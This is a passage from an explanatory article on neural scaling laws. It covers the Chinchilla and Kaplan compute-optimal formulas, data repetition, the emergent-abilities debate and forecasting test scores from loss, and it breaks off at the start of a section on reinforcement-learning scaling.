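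β = a / (1 + a)

For an exponent of 0.066, a must be about 0.07, so the frequency of a skill is almost inversely proportional to its rank. Word frequencies follow nearly the same pattern, known as Zipf's law, which makes this value plausible for text.

The theory could also explain why better models might lower the curve without changing its slope. A better model might need fewer examples of each skill, but it wouldn't change how common the skills are. Researchers have proved versions of the theory for a few simplified learning problems.

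Its weakness is that nobody can independently list and count the skills in a body of text, so the value of *a* comes from the learning curve it is supposed to explain. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power-law learning curves even with artificial data that had no built-in power law. Skill frequencies therefore can't be the only cause of these curves.

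### An exponent derived from language statistics

Cagnetta and colleagues claim to be the first to predict the exponent for modern language models from measurable properties of text. These properties are how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict when more of the preceding text is known. Their theory applies when data, rather than model size or compute, limits performance.

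The derivation has four steps:

1. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls in proportion to 1/n^δ.
2. A dataset of D tokens also contains chance correlations of about 1/√D, for the same reason that a coin doesn't land heads exactly half the time.
3. A model can learn to use a distant token only if the real correlation stands out from the chance ones. The longest usable context, n*, therefore grows in proportion to D^(1/(2δ)).
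4. With n tokens of context, the lowest possible loss lies above its final floor by an amount proportional to 1/n^γ. Substituting n* for n gives a reducible loss proportional to 1/D^(γ/(2δ)).

So the data exponent is

β = γ / (2δ)

The exponent of 0.5 from classical theory still applies to the chance correlations in step 2. The curve for language is flatter because more data helps mainly by lengthening the usable context, and each extension lowers the loss only slightly.

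The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by OpenAI's models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, they measured γ = 0.325 and δ = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should therefore make the usable context about 3.7 times as long and cut the loss by about 35%. For WikiText, the predicted exponent is 0.141. They then trained two types of Transformer on growing amounts of text, and the learning curves agreed with both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range.

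They also plotted the loss separately for each number of preceding tokens the model could see. The curves look very different, but they fall almost on top of each other after rescaling with γ and δ. This is stronger evidence than matching a single slope, because many curves had to line up using the same two numbers.

The theory has some weak points. It assumes that a model quickly learns to use its available context well. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but expect it to fail for shallow networks. Measuring γ also requires a trained language model, because most long passages appear too rarely for direct counting. Several types of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than of the model. The formula describes the loss above its floor, while the plots show the total loss, so the comparison works only if the floor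 is small over the tested range.

The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read passages of 100,000 tokens or more. In WikiText, correlations weaken at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. If the theory is right, the exponent could change as datasets grow.

Better learning methods may also be possible. Convolutional networks can learn simple artificial languages from less data than the theory suggests. Cagnetta and colleagues think an undiscovered design might do the same for real language, so that error would fall faster as the dataset grows.

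### Forecasting from a pilot dataset

Many developers start with a few hundred labelled examples and want to know how much thousands more would reduce error. They can train models on subsets of this pilot dataset, fit a power law to the resulting errors and extrapolate, but a curve that fits the pilot results well may still predict poorly for larger datasets.

One reason extrapolations can fail is that the fitted curve leaves out the floor, the loss that remains however large the dataset grows. Suppose the true loss is 1.7 + 3/x^0.3, where 1.7 is the floor and x is the dataset size relative to the smallest training set. As x goes from 1 to 10, the loss falls from 4.7 to 3.2. A power law without a floor can match the loss at both ends of this range and miss it by only 1.5% in the middle. But at x = 1,000 the same power law gives a loss of 1.49, which is below the floor, while the true loss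 is 2.08.

The small-data region causes the opposite error. If some pilot measurements come from models that are still close to guessing, the fitted line will be too flat and will underestimate the benefit of more data. *How much data do you need?* (2024) reports better predictions from an S-shaped curve, which can flatten at both ends and becomes an ordinary power law when all the measurements lie in the power-law region.

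In *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how far beyond the available data they could predict a classifier's performance. They trained classifiers on 60 to 360 medical images, such as chest X-rays and ultrasound scans, and predicted how well the classifiers would perform if trained on more images. For each prediction they gave a range that should contain the true result 95% of the time.

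For datasets up to twice the size of the pilot, a power law and an arctangent curve predicted results about equally well. For larger datasets, the power law was usually better. The researchers tested the power law's predicted ranges on seven tasks, repeating each experiment 100 times. With 5,000 images, about 14 times the pilot, the ranges contained the true result at least 98% of the time in every task. With 20,000 images, about 56 times the pilot, they almost always contained it in six tasks, but only 49% of the time in the seventh, which was detecting fluid around the lungs. The arctangent curve failed badly on several tasks, and its range for one lung condition never contained the true result.

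The power law has a good record partly because its predicted ranges were often wider than necessary. The ranges also relied on assumptions about how much performance could plausibly vary. Without these assumptions, the ranges for the lung-fluid task at 20,000 images never contained the true result. Harvey and colleagues trained only the final layer of a model already trained on ImageNet, so their results may not apply to models trained from scratch.

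Forecasting the error at a given dataset size is much safer than forecasting the data needed to reach a given error. If a developer of a word model knows only that the exponent lies between 0.056 and 0.076, they can predict that ten times as much data will lower the loss by 12% to 16%, ignoring any floor. That is precise enough for most decisions. But halving the loss could take from 9,000 to 240,000 times as much data.

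## Error as a joint function of data, model size and compute

A learning curve shows how error changes with more data when a developer can choose the best model size for each amount of data. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text, so the developer needs a formula that gives the error for any combination of model size and amount of text.

### Nine datasets and one formula

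Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained image classifiers on six datasets and language models on three. For ImageNet, they started with a 25.5-million-parameter network and 1.2 million images. They trained a model for every combination of seven model sizes, down to 1/4,096 of the original, and seven dataset sizes, down to 1/64, for 49 in total. They kept the settings fixed and changed only the sizes, whereas Hestness and colleagues had searched for good settings at each size.

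The same pattern appeared in all nine datasets. With the amount of data fixed, larger models at first had lower error, following a power law, and then stopped improving at a level that depended on the dataset. With the model size fixed, more data also helped at first and then stopped helping, at a level that depended on the model. The simplest formula with both properties adds two power laws to a floor:

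L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Rosenfeld and colleagues write m for model size and n for dataset size, and they swap α and β. A and B are constants that set the size of the two terms. If N grows while D stays the same, A/N^α shrinks towards zero but B/D^β doesn't change, so the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β.

This sum goes wrong for very small models and datasets, where it grows without limit although a model can't do much worse than guess. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore put the sum, here called P, into a second formula:

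predicted error = ε₀ × P / √(P² + η²)

Here ε₀ is the error of random guessing and η is a fitted constant. When P is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the predicted error is close to ε₀. When P is much smaller than η, the predicted error is nearly proportional to P, so it again follows the sum of power laws. The researchers chose this expression for convenience and don't claim it is the true law.

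To test the formula, they fitted it only to models with at most 1/16 of the full number of parameters, trained on at most 1/8 of the data. They then predicted the error of larger combinations of model and dataset, the largest of which took about 128 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The predictions were off by 4.5% on average for ImageNet and 0.5% for WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia text. The ImageNet deviations had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so some individual predictions missed by more than 5%. The formula also cannot describe a model that gets worse as it grows, which happened on some of the datasets.

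### The best split of a compute budget

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same core formula for language models, without the correction for guessing. Their models saw each token only once, so D is both the amount of distinct text and the length of training. The term B/D^β therefore also includes the loss from stopping after a limited number of training steps.

Suppose a developer has a compute budget C and wants the lowest loss. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

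L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

The second term falls as N grows and the third rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If a developer makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens to keep compute fixed, the model-size term falls by about α percent and the data term rises by about β percent. At the best split, the resulting changes in error cancel. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already derived this condition in 2019.

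Substituting D = C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D to C^(α/(α+β)). The input whose error term has the smaller exponent (α for N, β for D) gets the larger share of any growth in compute, because that term shrinks more slowly. If α and β are equal, both inputs grow with the square root of compute, and a developer with 100 times the compute should use a model 10 times as large and 10 times as many tokens.

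### Three estimates and a faulty fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent of N in three ways, using more than 400 models:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. This gave an exponent of 0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss formed a valley, and its lowest point moved with the budget. This gave 0.49.
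3. They fitted the formula for L to all the final losses, which gave 0.46.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) concluded that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion, and that the leading models of the time were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, trained with the same compute, had 70 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion tokens. It answered 67.6% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The paper acknowledges that these were its only two comparable training runs at that scale.

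In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the third method and found a mistake in it. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published graph, reading each run's model size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these points badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller number made it stop before it reached the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

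Early stopping also explains why the published margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Their own fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The correction raises the estimated floor on error for Hoffmann and colleagues' text from 1.69 to 1.82. For a model like Chinchilla, the old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which matches the first two methods and the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. The correction therefore strengthened their practical advice, but anyone who had used the published constants in the formula got the wrong split between model size and data.

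### One budget worked through

Take Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP and the corrected constants. Then C/6 is 9.6 × 10²², G is about 0.12 and the exponent of N is 0.3658/0.7136, or 0.513. The best model has about 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.33 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla. Other ways of spending the same budget give these losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
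|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.131 | 0.046 | 1.994 |
| 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 0.103 | 0.059 | 1.979 |
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 144 billion | 0.67 trillion | 0.063 | 0.099 | 1.979 |
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |

For a fixed compute budget, halving or doubling the model size from its optimum raises the loss by only 0.005. At Gopher's size of 280 billion parameters, the loss is about 0.019 above the minimum. That is small relative to the total loss, but most of the total is irreducible. With the best split between model size and data, a developer could match Gopher's loss with a little over half the compute.

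With the same constants, increasing only one input has a limited effect. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.53. Making the model ten times as large lowers this to 2.33, and an infinitely large model trained on the same data would still have a loss of 2.17. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold lowers the predicted loss to 2.13, which is lower than any increase in just one of them could achieve.

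When each compute budget C is split optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^(αβ/(α+β)), an exponent of 0.178 here. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues preferred larger models

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size (N) grows with compute (C) as C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens (D) as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute should make the model about 155 times as large and train it on about 6.5 times as many tokens. Equal growth would mean about 32 times as much of each. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

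Their reasoning was similar to the derivation above. They found that large models reach a given loss after fewer tokens than small ones, and described the loss as the sum of a term for model size, with an exponent of 0.077, and a term for the number of training steps, with an exponent of 0.76. A 1% increase in model size therefore shrinks the first term by about 0.08%, while a 1% increase in steps shrinks the second by about 0.76%. Long training looked wasteful as a result, and they advised developers to build a very large model and stop training well before it had finished improving. With these two terms alone, N would grow as C^0.91, but they also expected larger runs to process more text per step, which lowers the exponent to about 0.7.

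Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, on about half a token per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their results couldn't hold indefinitely. Data grew so slowly in their plan that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss their own learning curve gave for that much data. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that models at that point might have learned all the reliable information in text.

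Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues spread this decline over 131 billion tokens in every run, so a model measured much earlier still had a high learning rate and did worse than it would have if the decline had been timed to end at that point.

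This sounds plausible, but later experiments found that it explains little of the gap. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reproduces the older result and then removes its peculiarities one at a time. These are the exponents for a collection of filtered web text:

| Change, added to those above | Exponent of N |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
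| Count the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, without the decline | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count omits about 10% of the arithmetic in the larger models of the experiment and about 90% in the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. These models therefore appeared to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does. A batch of half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred training steps. All three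 problems affected small models most, which changed the slope of the line.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a simpler explanation. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary tables out of N, which matters most in small models, and most of their models were small. Pearce and Song used the formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants to simulate 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and left the tables out of the count as Kaplan and colleagues had. The resulting exponent was 0.78, although the formula itself implies 0.51. They then trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the tables.

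Both papers reject the learning-rate explanation, but they disagree on how much it matters what gets counted. In the step-by-step reproduction, counting the last layer closes a little over a third of the gap. The models Pearce and Song trained were so small that vocabulary tables made up most of them, which probably made the effect of counting look larger. Either way, an exponent measured on small models was a poor guide to runs costing millions of dollars.

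One part of the older work may have lasted better than its advice. Kaplan and colleagues joined data and model size in a single bracket:

L = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β

N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. In this formula, unlike the additive one, the benefit of more data depends on the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) combines this coupling with exponents like those of Hoffmann and colleagues. On one large set of training runs, the resulting formula's errors were about a third as large as the additive formula's when extrapolating to larger models, and less than half as large when extrapolating to larger datasets. The two formulas were about equally accurate for the most distant extrapolations.

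The figure of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the training data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues, who found that cleaner text lowers the best ratio.

### Small models trained on more text

The derivation minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute. A developer who expects many users also has to pay for running the model, at about 2N FLOP per token. If the model processes T tokens over its lifetime, the total is

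6ND + 2NT

A smaller N now reduces compute in both terms, so the best model is smaller and trains on more text than in the earlier calculation. Developers call this overtraining, which is unrelated to overfitting.

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 36 billion parameters can match the loss of the 72-billion-parameter model above if it trains on about 3.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. Training then takes 26% more compute, but processing each token afterwards takes half as much. The savings equal the extra training compute after about 2.1 trillion tokens. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, a rate that would reach this total in less than three weeks.

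More data can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. An 18-billion-parameter model would need about 24 trillion tokens and 4.5 times the original training compute to reach the same loss. Below about 11 billion parameters, the model-size term alone is too large, so no amount of text would be enough.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates the best combination of model size and training data for several levels of use. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens and expected to process 200 billion more in use, the best replacement has 5.4 billion parameters and trains on 367 billion tokens. It saves only 2.6% of the total compute, because using the model would take much less compute than training it. Heavier use makes a smaller model more attractive, and a smaller model also fits on fewer chips.

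Developers now go much further than these examples. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, describe 2,000 tokens per parameter as current practice for models that must be cheap to run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites work in which models were still improving beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter. It also notes that, with a fixed inference budget, a small model that writes a longer answer can do better than a large one that writes a short answer. Developers who rely on long answers therefore have another reason to keep their models small.

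### The value of repeated text

Overtraining uses up text quickly, and many languages don't have much. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) mentions Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian, for which a well-known web collection holds on the order of 100 million tokens after filtering. A developer who is short of text can train on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an epoch.

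Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and for up to 1,500 epochs, to measure how much repeated tokens help compared with new ones. Repeating data for up to four epochs, instead of using the same number of new tokens, had almost no effect on loss. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

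They describe the decline with a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have the same value:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) derives the formula as a smooth approximation to the sum of a geometric series, in which each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. An R* of 15 corresponds to a decline of about 6% per pass.

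| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Value in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 1 × U |
| 4 | 4 × U | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 16 × U | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 40 × U | 14.9 × U |
| No limit | No limit | 16 × U |

Replacing D with D′ extends the loss formula to repeated text. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly replace the parameter count of oversized models with an effective number of parameters. They found that extra parameters lost their value faster than extra passes over the data, so they advised developers to spend additional compute mainly on more passes. In a test with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, they compared a model sized by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule with one that had 27% fewer parameters and was trained for more passes. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

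"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also found that when text is scarce, adding Python code to the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even when all the tests were in ordinary language.

Their formula allows effective data to level off but never fall, so it cannot describe a loss that rises during training. This happened in some of their runs, including those with 44 epochs, as the model memorized the text. They left most of these runs out of the fit and expected that measures against memorization could prevent the problem.

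### Fixed data and ample compute

Kim and colleagues tested this expectation in 2025. They noted that pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows about 3%, and asked how a developer should train if text were limited but compute were not. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes the same approach and looks for the lowest loss that a fixed set of distinct tokens allows at each model size, regardless of compute.

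Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens of filtered web text. With ordinary settings, both too many passes and too many parameters made the model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay to limit memorization. The largest models did best with a value of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the model grew, up to 140 times the size that Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio recommends:

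L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions

The exponent is three times the usual 0.34 for model size, so the loss quickly approaches its limit of 3.43 as parameters are added. Averaging the outputs of several models, a method called ensembling, can lower the loss further. Kim and colleagues did this with 300-million-parameter models trained from different random starting points. Three such models together had a loss below 3.43, and the estimated limit for very many of them, after further tuning, was 3.27, probably because each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text.

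Combining larger models with larger ensembles gave a result that the ordinary method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match. Running many models takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

The newer *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds a penalty for overfitting to the loss formula, so the formula can account for harm from repetition. Past a threshold that depends on the amount of data, further passes make the model worse, and extra compute is better used on a larger model. Muennighoff and colleagues had favored more passes. The researchers trained the model that was optimal under each formula, and the one chosen with their own formula reached the lowest loss. They also found that strong weight decay cuts overfitting by about 70%,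 so how often a developer can usefully repeat text depends on the training method as well as the text.

Developers rarely run short of every kind of text at once. A developer may have plenty of English web pages but very little medical or Slovenian text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the formulas to this case, in which the developer repeats only the scarce part of the mixture.

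If the fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would postpone a shortage of text by almost two years, assuming training sets keep growing at their past rate. But it is far from certain to hold, because Kim and colleagues' main experiments used 200 million tokens and Meta trained Llama 3 on 75,000 times as many. The researchers' tests on larger samples suggest that the saving persists. However, the figure of 5.17 for the saving compares two estimated limits that both assume unlimited compute, so a developer with a limited budget would get only part of it.

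## From lower error to greater capability

The formulas for model size, data and compute predict how well a model guesses the next token. People who use or regulate AI systems want to know other things, such as whether a model can add long numbers, repair a program or pass an exam. Developers can't work this out from the loss, partly because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives each of these tokens rises from 14% to 100%, its average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this averaging as one reason why loss is a poor guide to test scores. Another is that no simple type of curve fits every task, because some scores rise steadily with scale while others level off or fall.

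### A task of 50 steps

Many useful tasks consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. At 99% reliability per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. In the table below, each row halves the error of the row above:

| Chance of failing at one step | Chance of completing all 50 |
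|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 73% |

If error per step follows a power law without a floor, each halving of the error requires multiplying the input by the same factor. The first halving adds only 7 percentage points to the completion rate, while the next two add 21 and 25. A developer who looks only at completed tasks will therefore see almost no progress at first and then a lot. With 100 test tasks, there is a 60% chance that the model in the top row completes none of them and so looks entirely incapable.

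The loss on the answers changes much less. If each step is a single token, 90% reliability corresponds to a loss of 0.105 nats and 99% to 0.010.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the model can't correct a mistake. Both assumptions are usually false for real tasks, so the exact percentages matter less than the shape of the curve.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

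*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In the paper's plots, scores stay close to chance over a wide range of training compute, then rise sharply. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ FLOP. The paper concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

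One of their cases shows that a flat curve can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the problem. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and about eight times the training compute, did better than chance.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring creates most of these jumps. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability of about p^L, as in the 50-step task. A smooth rise in p then looks like a sudden new ability when only perfect answers count.

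They tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers earned credit, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. Adding test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

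They also looked at the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which both give a point or nothing. The researchers also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct pictures, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a picture as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to emerge.

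The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already found that cross-entropy improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores were still close to chance, but they objected that this didn't explain the later jump or make its timing predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues argued only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, and stated that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in general.

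Later experiments found jumps that smoother scoring doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. For the exams, the researchers also measured the probability the model gave to the correct choice, which can change gradually, and found the same threshold. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues say a better Brier score doesn't always mean progress on the task, but a sceptic could take the earlier improvement as a sign of gradual learning.

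Chance during training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for models that had learned to add longer numbers and one for those that hadn't. The share of models that learned to do this mostly grew gradually with size. But researchers usually train one model per size, so their accuracy curve jumps when one model lands in the low cluster and the next larger one lands in the high cluster. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

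They found something similar in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They replaced its last layers with random values, trained it further on news mixed with questions from the MMLU exam, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most of the models scored near zero. With 10%, some scored near zero and others at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more than 20%, all scored around 25% or higher. The models near zero did worse than guessing because they failed to give a valid answer. Much of the jump therefore comes from learning the exam's format and is little evidence that the models know its subjects.

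A smoother score may also be the wrong thing to predict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a model's usefulness often depends on the all-or-nothing result. A program with one wrong line may be worthless, even if it is much closer to working than last year's attempt. The paper adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which is too late to forecast it.

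So the reply rebutted the strong claim that abilities generally appear from nothing at some scale. But the original claim's practical warning still stands, since a flat score in small models doesn't show that larger ones will fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes from later evidence that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which jumps reflect a change in how the model works internally.

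### Predicting test scores from loss

In experiments by Du and colleagues, models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed. This makes loss a better guide to a model's abilities than compute or model size. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, so the ability to do well on MMLU does not appear at a fixed amount of compute.

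But the models in those experiments all learned from the same data. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which used several training datasets. Only 18 tasks (39%) closely followed the expected pattern, a linear relationship between the score and a transformed loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend or rose suddenly. The test is strict because a task fails it if the improvement comes in a jump, even when large models do much better.

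Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of held-out text can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it was measured on program code. The details of an experiment matter too. Two studies shared ten tasks, and at least three of these showed different trends in the two studies. In one of the three cases, this was because the models in one study had losses too similar to show a trend.

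*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and reports a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that helps explain the disagreement. Loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model design and vocabulary change. A developer comparing two model sizes on one dataset can therefore rely on loss much more than one comparing two datasets. Loss is least reliable for outsiders comparing companies, since each company has its own data.

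More detailed information about the loss improves the forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network to predict a model's test scores for the rest of a training run. The network is given the scores from the early part of the run and the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the usual S-shaped formulas. Predicting the rest of a run is easier than predicting a larger model's scores before its training starts.

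### Fitting many existing models together

Most researchers can't afford to train models at many sizes, and a family of published models usually has only three to five. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by combining 77 published models from 21 families:

1. They collected every model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.
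2. They looked for a few weighted sums of these scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three sums captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%.
3. Within each family, they found that general ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.
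4. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a harder task from the three sums.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP of training compute and predicting the scores of the other 30. The test included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For two of these, both arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that value because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. With so many models on one graph, the supposed jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves, and the predictions were accurate. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues had also published their formulas in May 2024, before the release of 20 further models, and the forecasts for the four tasks were accurate for these models too.

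The method also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many rounds of action. The researchers fitted the curve only to clearly weaker models and found programming scores especially informative.

This is the best evidence that many jumps are predictable, but the method predicts scores on hard tests from scores on easy ones. To use it for a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer has to assume the model will turn compute into ability as efficiently as an existing model family does. The method also requires some models that already do slightly better than chance on the task. Researchers use similar combined scores to measure algorithmic progress.

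### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. This can make a model much better at mathematics or programming. The process doesn't train the model to predict web text, so there is no reason for the pre-training loss to fall, and it may rise.

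Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this phase. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 to measure the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct. Their formula is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

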